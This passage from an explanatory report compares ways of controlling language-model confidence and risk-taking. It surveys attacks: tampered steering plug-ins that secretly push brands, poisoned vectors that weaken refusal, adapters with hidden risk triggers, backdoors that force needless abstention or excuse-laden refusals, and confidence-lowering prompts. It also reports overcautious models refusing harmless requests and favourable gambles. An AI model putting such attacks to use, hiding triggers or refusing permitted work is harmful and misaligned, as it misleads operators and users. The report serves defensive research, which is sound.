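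The researchers tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and measured confidence in seven ways. They scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without an attack, the typical score was 0.72 to 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or lower, meaning that wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. An attacker without that knowledge could lower confidence in the answers the model was sure of and raise it in the answers it doubted. This brought the score to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures on which the researchers tried it.

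Many services use confidence as a gate, accepting confident answers and sending the rest to a person. In the worst case, the attack made a gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. In eight of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the attacked gate left the service less accurate than it would have been if it had accepted every answer. When the attack targeted the gate directly, this happened in all 12.

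The attacker needs the weights of the service's model, because the altered images had little effect on other models. Heavy JPEG compression also shrank the range over which the attack could move confidence by a quarter to two-thirds. The experiment demonstrates an attack through images and gives little evidence about whether changes to text could be as precise.

### An attacker who can change the server or a shared file

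Someone with access to a company's serving system may need to change only one number, the steering strength, and the company might not notice. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries and found no digital signatures or file fingerprints to show that a vector was genuine. Steering plug-ins could read and change the residual stream at any layer, and the libraries kept no log of what the plug-ins did.

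Yan and colleagues then built a malicious plug-in to test the risk. It was presented as a way to strengthen refusal, which it did. But when a user asked for shopping advice, it switched to a second vector that made the model recommend a particular brand, praise it and play down its competitors. Across five models and six brands, the manipulation succeeded up to 97.8% of the time, while the models still refused most harmful requests.

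A company that tested only the advertised function would therefore have been satisfied with the plug-in. The experiment measured brand recommendations, so it is conjecture that a vector for confidence or risk would also stay hidden. It is plausible, though, because a model that recommends one brand every time gives an operator a clearer warning sign than one that orders slightly too many chargers.

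A shared vector can also be harmful without any switching code. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) altered the example texts from which users compute a vector. They replaced 4% to 6% of the tokens, mostly with near-synonyms, so that the vector also steered the model away from refusing. The vectors were for harmless features such as writing in Spanish or lower case, and most still produced those features about as well as the original vectors.

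The altered vectors made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B comply with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than clean vectors did at the same strength. The same search could in principle alter a vector to increase confidence or risk-taking, but the researchers tested only refusal.

#### A hidden preference for risk

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. Researchers used adapters to train Gemma 3 12B on 288 choices between a risky and a safe option. They also trained the model to choose the risky option when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and the safe one otherwise.

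They then tried to get the same behaviour from a single steering vector. This worked for a few of the trigger phrases, with good accuracy on new questions. The result is surprising because the program added the same vector at the last token every time, whether or not the trigger phrase was present.

Attention probably explains why the trigger works. At each token, the model computes a query, compares it with a key from each earlier token, and draws most on the tokens whose keys match. The vector changes the query at the last token. The researchers suggest that the new query matches the trigger phrase, whose tokens happen to carry information that pushes the model towards risk. When they restored the original model's queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working. The condition therefore arises from how the vector, the prompt and the model's existing weights combine.

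This makes a downloaded adapter hard to inspect. A small file with no explicit "if this phrase appears" rule isn't necessarily safe. Ordinary tests would also mislead an operator looking for a cautious setting, because this model chooses safely when the phrase is absent.

Asking the model doesn't help detect a hidden trigger either. When the researchers asked models whether their behaviour depended on one, those trained with a trigger were no more likely to say yes than those without.

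Inspecting a steering vector may not reveal its purpose. One vector for safe choices, recovered from an adapter, was closest to words such as "cautious" and "reduced", but another trained directly for the same purpose was closest to a fragment of computer code. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so a search for copies of a known risk vector could miss a new one.

The finding is preliminary and comes from one model. Accuracy was much worse in a harder version that would be more useful to an attacker, where the model had to keep its normal behaviour without the trigger instead of always choosing safely.

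Two studies have tested ways to detect backdoors in ordinary adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tried two checks. The first ran each adapter on a fixed set of probe questions, which works only if some of them resemble the unknown trigger. The second measured only the size of the adapter's changes to the weights, and it separated all the poisoned adapters in the test from the clean ones. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also uses only the weights, but assumes that the attacker hasn't adjusted the adapter to escape detection. It is unknown whether these checks would detect a preference that fits in one vector.

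### An attacker with only a prompt

An attacker without access to the model or its files has to change the same internal state through text. *Decoy Direction Optimization* cites an earlier finding that this happens with refusal: many jailbreak prompts suppress the internal refusal feature that people with the weights remove directly.

Text in the prompt can shift a model's stated confidence along the same direction as Miao and Ungar's vector, because they built that vector from the internal changes that notes in the prompt caused. For risk-taking, the evidence is only behavioural. Telling GPT-4o-mini to set itself a target tripled its bankruptcies in the investment game, but nobody could look inside the model to see what had changed.

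#### How far text moves stated confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports the most detailed test. They attacked Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 on medical, general-knowledge and commonsense questions, using only the models' replies to guide the search. Some attacks made small changes to a question, such as typos or synonyms. Of these, the most successful on average substituted, swapped or deleted words. It lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by about 18 points on those questions.

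Other attacks added a fixed piece of text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every question. The table compares two kinds of optimised text with 20 random words about confidence. An answer counts as "changed" only if it was right before the attack.

| Text added | Llama 3 8B, confidence lost | Llama 3 8B, right answers changed | GPT-3.5, confidence lost | GPT-3.5, right answers changed |
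|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
| Optimised words | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| Optimised sentences | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% |

The largest drop in confidence in any one setting was 29.5 points, in Llama. The drops are mostly due to the optimisation, since random words had almost no effect on confidence on average. But random words changed nearly as many of Llama's right answers as the optimised words did, so the changed answers mostly reflect how unstable Llama's answers were rather than the effect of the attack.

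When Obadinma and Zhu altered questions for the larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, average confidence fell by 4 to 7 points, and 13% to 27% of right answers changed. All four models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

Common defences worked poorly. Rewording the prompt or randomly altering it changed the stated confidence on most questions even without an attack, by as much as 43 points. Filters that look for unnatural or suspicious text missed most of the attacks.

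#### Raising confidence

These optimised attacks only lowered confidence, whereas an attacker seeking overcommitment would want to raise it. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks that raise confidence to have less room to change it, because the models already state high confidence. Plain requests can still raise it. Adding the statement "I'm 100% confident" to a question raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 69% to 97% under one way of asking, but most increases were much smaller.

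More worryingly, an attacker may not need to raise a model's confidence if it stays high while the model makes more mistakes. Obadinma and Zhu used film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge them, not to change the models' confidence. Llama's accuracy fell from 62% to 42%, but its average confidence fell only from 74% to 71%.

Confident wording can have a similar effect. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) describes earlier tests by Sakib and colleagues, in which small open models accepted false statements more often after "As we know" than after "I think". A seller could exploit this by writing on a product page that everyone knows a charger fits every 14-inch laptop. It is still unknown whether a current shopping agent would order the charger without checking, and that will depend on the agent's tools as well as its confidence.

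### Forcing needless abstention

An attacker could also lower the model's confidence. If the office's assistant became 20 points less confident, its confidence in its best requests would fall from 90% to 70% and it would order nothing. The office would lose its $480 gain and have to answer 100 questions. The office might then switch off the confidence check or steer the model to be bolder. Either change would leave the assistant overcommitting once the attack stopped.

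*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) demonstrates a hidden version of this. The researchers fine-tuned models so that a trigger in the prompt made all the options almost equally probable, while the original answer stayed slightly ahead. With four options, each would have a probability of about 25%. A person reading the answers would see nothing wrong, but a gate that required 75% confidence would withhold all of them, including the correct ones.

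*Watch your steps* (2025) hides the change until a customer fine-tunes the downloaded model, which then begins to refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses. On some fine-tuning datasets the refusal rate at least doubled, but fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, didn't trigger the attack. An operator who tests a model before fine-tuning it would need to test it again afterwards.

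### Defending the control itself

#### Signatures, limits and logs

Signing a vector and giving it a version number would let a company check that it is running the file it approved. This is only a proposal for the libraries that Yan and colleagues audited. The check would catch a file that someone swapped later, but not a harmful file that the publisher had signed. Aidakhmetov and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee, a certificate proving that the vector comes from the published texts. Their altered vectors would still pass, because the problem was in the texts themselves. A company that writes its own texts and computes its own vector avoids that risk.

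A limit on the vector's length or strength would not have caught the altered vectors either, because in seven of eight cases the altered vector was almost exactly as long as the clean one. A limit could stop an intruder from choosing an extreme strength, but it would have to be tight. In the Gemma abstention experiment, a vector only 6% as long as the activation made the model answer almost every question.

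Removing the harmful part of the vector worked better. Aidakhmetov and colleagues recovered about 82% of the lost protection by projecting out the refusal direction. The same repair did little for Li and colleagues, whose vectors weakened refusal by accident. The difference makes sense because the attacker in the first study had deliberately put the damage along the direction that the defence removes. An attacker who knew about the defence could try another direction. To defend against overcommitment, the operator would first have to find the right direction to remove.

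Yan and colleagues also tested a defence that works while the model runs. It suppresses unusual changes to the activations and corrects how the activations develop from layer to layer. In the configuration they tested, it cut their plug-in's success rate by 80%. That is useful, but a single result against their own attack doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

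Logging the vector, layers and strength used for every request is simpler, but so far it has only been proposed. A log would reveal that an intruder had changed the strength, unless the intruder could also edit the log. If the vector was harmful from the start, the entries would look normal.

#### Fixed questions that reveal a changed threshold

An operator can also test the behaviour directly by keeping a secret set of borderline questions and asking them at regular intervals. Suppose the model answers 10% of such questions under the approved setting and 60% under a setting that has moved towards overcommitment. The operator asks 20 and raises an alarm if the model answers seven or more. The approved setting would cause a false alarm in about one in 400 tests, and the operator would miss the altered setting in about one in 150.

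The test needs borderline questions because a changed threshold hardly affects easy ones. It should also include questions that the approved setting answers comfortably, to catch an attack that forces abstention. For steered thresholds, this test is still a proposal. The closest tested method is the probe set for adapters. Both would miss a change that depends on a trigger unless one of the questions happens to contain something like that trigger.

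#### Checking confidence outside the steered model

A second model can judge whether an answer is right without relying on the first model's confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this against their image attack. The table shows how well the second model separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 12 pairs of models.

| What the attacker could do to the second model | Score (0.5 is chance) |
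|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| Nothing, but the attack on the first model continues | 0.571 |
| Send it inputs and read its scores | 0.480 |
| Use its weights | 0.287 |

When the attacker had no access to the second model, the attack did much less damage to that model's confidence than to the first model's, which scored about 0.05 on the same images. Keeping the second model private therefore helps, as does hiding its scores. But the second model was a weak judge even without an attack, so it would miss many wrong answers.

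Using a second model to check the first one's answers should work better against a tampered steering vector than against an altered image, because both models see the image but the vector changes only the model it is added to. Nobody has yet tested this on steered confidence or risk. The second model could still be misled if it relied on the first model's explanation, since a steered model may argue persuasively for an answer it should have withheld.

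## When prompts, training or outside thresholds do the job better

An operator who already checks a model's confidence from outside may not need to steer the model. Ordinary code can withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. The operator can also ask for caution in the prompt or train it into the model. Steering is worth its side effects only if it beats these alternatives on the same task, which it has seldom done so far.

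### A threshold outside the model

The operator has the model answer several hundred past questions with known answers and records its confidence each time. The operator then groups the answers by confidence and counts the right ones in each group, which gives a table for converting the model's confidence into a chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues removed most of the calibration error in their abstention study this way. Separate code then applies the rule from decision theory, releasing an answer only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c).

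Suppose the shopping assistant has five answers about whether a charger fits, and that a right answer gains one point while a wrong one loses three (c = 3). An answer with chance p of being right then earns 4p − 3 points on average, which is positive only above the 75% threshold.

| Answer | Confidence the model states | Share right at that confidence in past data | Average points if released | Decision |
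|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 92% | 0.68 | Release |
| B | 95% | 84% | 0.36 | Release |
| C | 90% | 70% | −0.20 | Hold back |
| D | 80% | 55% | −0.80 | Hold back |
| E | 60% | 30% | −1.80 | Hold back |

Releasing A and B earns 1.04 points on average, while releasing all five loses 1.76. If the code applied the 75% threshold to the stated confidence, it would also release C and D and the total would fall to 0.04, so nearly all of the 1.04 points come from calibration.

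The code can also determine what happens to an answer it holds back. Suppose asking the user for the charger's part number loses 0.1 points and raises the chance of being right to 90%. Asking then scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points on average, which is more than answering outright whenever p is below 87.5%. The assistant should therefore ask about B too. If the user can't supply the part number, the code can pass the question to a member of staff.

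Changing c to 9 moves the threshold to 90%, and only A passes. The model doesn't change, so its refusals and reasoning can't get worse.

The method works only as well as the confidence scores it uses. If 84 of 100 past answers in a group were right, the true share could plausibly be from 77% to 91%, so groups near the threshold need more data. Calibration also doesn't change the ranking of answers, so code can select good answers better from GPT-4o than from Gemma 3 27B, whose confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

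Code that filters a model's answers can't release an answer the model never gave. If a model abstains too often, an operator can tell it to always give its best answer and use the code to withhold answers instead. This works when the model abstains because it lacks knowledge, but it would be reckless for harmful requests, which need their own safeguard.

In one direct comparison, withholding answers below a probability threshold worked better than steering on Hasanov and colleagues' questions that listed no correct option.

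The same idea could extend to risk, though this has not been tested. The model would estimate the prices and probabilities, and code would choose between the options using the operator's coefficient of risk aversion, α. A wrong estimate of how often used laptops arrive broken could still lead to a bad purchase, but the operator could see the estimate and correct it.

### Asking for caution in the prompt

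A prompt needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any hosted model. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question five times, with instructions ranging from "very cautious" to "very confident". The very cautious version told the model to give most of its answers low confidence. On a counting task, answers that GPT-3.5 gave at 100% confidence were right about half the time with the plain prompt and about 90% of the time with the very cautious one.

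The full method combines the five replies:

final confidence = average confidence × answer agreement × confidence agreement

Answer agreement is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Confidence agreement is 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the average confidence and σ its standard deviation. The final confidence is the average confidence multiplied by both agreement scores. If the five confidences are 50%, 70%, 90%, 90% and 100%, then μ is 80% and σ is about 18%, which gives a confidence agreement of 0.82. If four of the five answers match, the final confidence is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.82, or about 52%. The final confidence is therefore lower when pushing the model to be bold or careful changes its answer.

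When the models reasoned step by step, the method cut average calibration error across seven sets of questions from 29.8 to 12.7 points in GPT-3.5 and from 10.7 to 7.2 points in GPT-4. GPT-4's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with its score rising from 0.66 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A fixed steering vector usually can't improve that separation.

Some of this improvement comes simply from asking five times. Repeating one prompt and measuring agreement gave GPT-3.5 a score of 0.73, close to the 0.75 from five different prompts. Varying the prompts helped Llama 3 70B more, giving a score of 0.75, against 0.65 for the repeated prompt.

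The formula can only lower the average confidence, so it can worsen the calibration of a well-calibrated model. GPT-4's calibration error on business ethics, for example, rose from 6.1 to 9.3 points. An operator would still want to fit a table on past data afterwards, and each question would take five calls.

Prompts can also change risk-taking a lot. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use, where the safest answers total 13. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 with a cautious one and 44.6 with an aggressive one. But an operator can't work out from these scores which wording would produce a certainty equivalent of $38 for a $100 coin flip.

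Wang and colleagues prompted models with up to 40 examples of choices that a particular utility function would make, but more examples did not make the models match the function better on new gambles. When prompts stated a confidence threshold, GPT-4o adjusted to it but did not follow it closely, and small open models barely responded to it.

### Training a model to match a utility function

Fine-tuning on the same kind of choices worked much better. Wang and colleagues picked a target utility function, used it to choose between pairs of gambles, and trained models to make the same choices. They compared supervised fine-tuning on the chosen options with DPO, which also uses the rejected ones.

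When trained to choose as a constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility function with α = 0.1 would, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched 94.7% of new target choices after supervised fine-tuning and 96.4% after DPO. The utility function itself would match only 98.7%, because the researchers built some randomness into the target choices. The training method mattered more for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which matched 73.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.1% after DPO.

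A model can sometimes match a target's choices closely without learning its utility curve. If α = 0.1 were applied to plain dollars, a gamble's worst outcome would decide nearly every choice for amounts around $100, so a model could succeed by comparing worst outcomes. Qwen's result on a much milder target is more informative. After DPO, Qwen matched that target on 94.0% of choices, close to the best possible 96.8%.

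The trained preference carried over only partly to other tasks. When the DPO-trained Qwen model chose among four gambles instead of two, its agreement with the α = 0.1 target fell to 84.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, training changed financial risk-taking most and had smaller effects on health, social and ethical risks. Training models to seek risk changed their preference and also made them rate the risks as less serious, so a shopping assistant trained this way might understate the chance that a used laptop is broken.

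### Training in a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tested character training that starts from a written description of an agent instead of examples of its choices. The description has 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gives the CARA formula with α = 0.01. A copy of the model with this description in its prompt is the teacher. The student, which doesn't have the description, writes replies to 960 everyday dilemmas, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. None of the dilemmas uses the benchmark's format of lettered options with numerical odds.

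The table gives the share of choices that match the α = 0.01 target. The benchmark columns are averages across three levels of stakes. The new formats are the embedded, tool-based, verbal and budget versions of the questions.

| Model | Benchmark: no description | In prompt | Trained in | New formats: no description | In prompt | Trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 55% | 82% | 89% |
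| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 28% | 92% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 47% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 53% | 84% | 75% |

In the benchmark's own format, putting the description in the prompt beat training it into the model for three of the four models, though a trained disposition remains if someone removes the prompt. The training results are slightly inflated because the researchers tried twelve versions of the description and used the one with the best benchmark score. Wording made a large difference. In Gemma 4 31B, the best version scored 91%, while the same content rewritten as procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources…") scored 77%.

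#### The student that was too cautious

Gemma 4 31B had the best benchmark score of any student but was the worst calibrated. It declined all 64 favourable gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 should accept, while the untrained model and the model with the description in its prompt accepted all 64. When the student had a budget to divide, it never put anything into the gamble, although the target agent would have staked between 8% and 69%.

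The reason may be that the Gemma student didn't write out the calculation. Its typical reply to the budget question was two tokens long. The two Qwen students typically wrote about 2,500 and 3,900 tokens, working through the utilities, and staked close to the right amount in 86% and 75% of cases. A model seems to need the calculation to reach a particular degree of caution, and without it the Gemma student always played safe. This is another reason to do the calculation in code.

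#### Effects outside the target

Training also made models choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later more often. Averaged over the twelve versions, the share of such answers rose from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 7% to 26% in Gemma 4 31B. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained the same models on an unrelated character who runs a small mineral museum. After that training, the share was 53% in the Qwen model and 6% in the Gemma model. So part of the rise in Qwen came from character training in general, while the rise in Gemma came from the risk-averse content.

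Thornley and MacAskill's proposal for risk-averse AIs relies on promises of payment. An AI that cares less about later rewards would value those promises less, which could undermine the reason for wanting it to be risk-averse.

In one model, the caution also extended to other people's money. The description limits the risk aversion to the agent's own resources, and the agent is supposed to follow a user's preferences when handling the user's resources. With a user's money, the share of choices matching the α = 0.01 target still rose from 23% to 57% in Gemma 4 12B, but only from 21% to 26% in Gemma 4 31B. General knowledge barely changed in any of the four models.

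### A trained dial

*DIAL* (2026) is a cross between training and steering, and aims at the gradual settings that prompts lack. The starting point is a formula for following an instruction at level α (which here has nothing to do with risk aversion):

P(next token) ∝ P(without the instruction)^(1−α) × P(with the instruction)^α

At α = 1, the formula is equivalent to ordinary prompting. Suppose a model opens with a hedge 20% of the time by default and 60% of the time when told to be cautious. The formula gives 38% at α = 0.5 and 90% at α = 2.

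Using the formula directly requires running the model twice for every token, so the researchers trained a small add-on that edits the residual stream to produce nearly the same probabilities in one run. For each token, the add-on uses the instruction and the recent text to compute a direction and a boundary, then moves the activation only if it falls short of the boundary. This is a form of gated steering that the researchers trained at many strengths between weak and strong. Training the add-on for Gemma 2 9B took about four hours on one graphics processor, and it also works for instructions that were not in its training data.

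One benchmark asks a model to work a concept such as "Shakespeare" into fluent, relevant replies and scores them from 0 to 2. A plain prompt scored 1.05, while steering with difference in means scored 0.32 and steering with SAE features scored 0.19. *DIAL* scored 1.06 alone at level 2 and 1.20 when combined with a prompt. The measured presence of the concept rose smoothly with the level, but writing the desired level into the prompt did not give this gradual control.

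In Gemma 2 9B, the add-on alone scored 54% on instructions that a program can check, such as replying in a set format, compared with 73% for a prompt and 77% for the two together. High levels can also make replies less coherent. The tests cover concepts, characters and formatting, so an operator who wanted to adjust how readily the model abstains would still have to measure which level corresponds to which threshold, and might find that the same change in level affects some questions more than others.

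### Where steering wins and where it loses

The fairest comparisons test several methods on the same model. Cooper Stickland and colleagues did this in 2024, trying to make Llama 2 7B Chat more resistant to jailbreaks. In a "prefill" attack, the attacker writes the first 50 tokens of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. The last column is a score out of 10 for how well the model handles ordinary conversation.

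| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steering, strongest setting | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Cautious prompt, first version | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Cautious prompt, second version | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

Steering beat both prompts against the prefill attack and left the model slightly more helpful. It may have worked better because the vector acts on every token, including those the attacker has written. The prompts did better against ordinary jailbreaks, but they also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Fine-tuning had the best balance. It scored 78% on the prefill attack, only two requests out of 50 worse than steering, and barely reduced helpfulness.

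The researchers also tried first training the model so that steering would disturb its ordinary answers less. At the strongest setting, this raised helpfulness from 4.67 to 5.17 without changing resistance to either attack. They concluded that steering usefully supplements fine-tuning but does not replace it.

Steering beat prompting more clearly on sycophancy, where a vector against agreeing with the user reduced the model's preference for wrong answers suggested by users more than a prompt telling it to ignore them did. Steering was less effective than training at increasing risk aversion. At astronomical stakes, the steered model made safe choices 39% of the time, compared with 52% after DPO and 70% after supervised fine-tuning. All these results come from small models, and the experiment by Cooper Stickland and colleagues is old enough that current models may needlessly refuse far fewer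 requests when prompted to be cautious.

The next table compares the methods as an operator would meet them.

| | Steering vector | Prompt | Fine-tuning or character training | DIAL | Outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Smooth over a usable range that differs by model and task | Large shifts, few dependable levels | Can match a chosen function closely in the training format | Gradual for style; untested on caution | Exact rule, limited by the confidence signal |
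| Undoing it | At once, for each request | At once | Unload the adapter or restore the old weights | At once | At once |
| Cost per setting | Minutes to build, much longer to test | A few words, or five calls per question | A training run | None after a few hours of training | One number, after collecting test answers |
| Access needed | Activations | Text | Weights, or a provider's training service | Activations | A confidence score, which can be text |
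| Side effects | Can weaken refusals and accuracy | Can refuse harmless requests | Over-caution, taste for immediate reward | Less coherent text at high levels | None on the model; more work for users and staff |
| Tampering | Exposed to anyone who can change the server or vector file | Exposed to conflicting text | Harder to alter by prompt, but adapters can hide triggers | Exposed like a vector | Code is easy to protect, but attacks on confidence can fool it |
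| New conditions | Strength can mean something different in an agent | Can fade in long conversations | Varies by model and format | Worked on unseen instructions | Needs recalibration when questions change |

Any method that leaves the final choice to the model can fail when the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% of a gamble's average value for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout. Researchers mostly steer small open models of this kind, so their success is weak evidence that steering would work on a frontier model whose caution already changes with the stakes. Code that applies a fixed formula avoids this drift, though the probabilities it gets from the model might still change with the stakes.

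### Who offers steering now

Open-source tools for steering are easy to find, and most of the recent ones extend vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models to many users at once. Ko and Chen (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v0* that vLLM doesn't by itself let operators change activations, so they wrote a plug-in at IBM Research that does. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, accepts a steering vector with each request and tracks which tokens in a shared batch the vector applies to. Its documentation, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, explains how to send vectors to a server from Inspect, a framework for testing AI models.

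*EasySteer* (2025), also built on vLLM, reports running 11.4 times as fast as the earlier library repeng. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that includes both steering and methods that act on the prompt, the weights or the output, which should make fair comparisons easier. These tools let companies deploy steering, but they aren't evidence that any company relies on it to control caution.

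ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes a demonstration by the finance company Ramp that let users push a model towards chosen concepts. Ramp gave up on Qwen2.5 7B because it was unstable, and tried 1,280 combinations of settings on Gemma 3 27B before choosing which layers to steer and how strongly. Goodfire went further by offering steering to outside developers through a public interface. Korznikov and colleagues used that interface to make a steered Llama write a scam email.

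No large model provider seems to have publicly documented a customer setting that controls risk, refusal or confidence by editing activations. The software engineer Goedecke points out in a blog post that only OpenAI could offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5. He also thinks Anthropic uses training instead of steering to get the behavior it wants from a model. That is an outsider's reading, and a provider could be using steering internally without announcing it.

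Control from outside the model is more developed as a product than steering inside it. In June 2026 the vLLM project announced a new version of its Semantic Router, which routes production requests using rules that operators can inspect and replay. A confidence threshold could sit in the same place, between the user and the model, though the router itself isn't one.

### Choosing a method

1. Write the target as a number, such as c for wrong answers or α for gambles, and measure the unmodified model at the stakes and in the harness it will face. If it already meets the target, leave it alone.
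2. If the decision is whether to answer, ask or escalate, calibrate the model's confidence on held-out questions and put the threshold in code. For gambles, try having the model estimate the odds and payoffs while code makes the choice.
3. If the confidence signal is too weak, or the behaviour runs through the whole reply, try several prompts. Count needless refusals as well as the errors the prompt prevents.
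4. If the setting has to hold for every user and survive a missing prompt, fine-tune. Test the result in formats that the training didn't use, and include favourable gambles that the model ought to accept.
5. Consider steering if you control the serving software and need settings that differ from request to request, or if prompts have failed on a behaviour such as sycophancy. Deploy it only if it beats the best prompt on the same questions and passes the safety tests, and keep the outside threshold in place.
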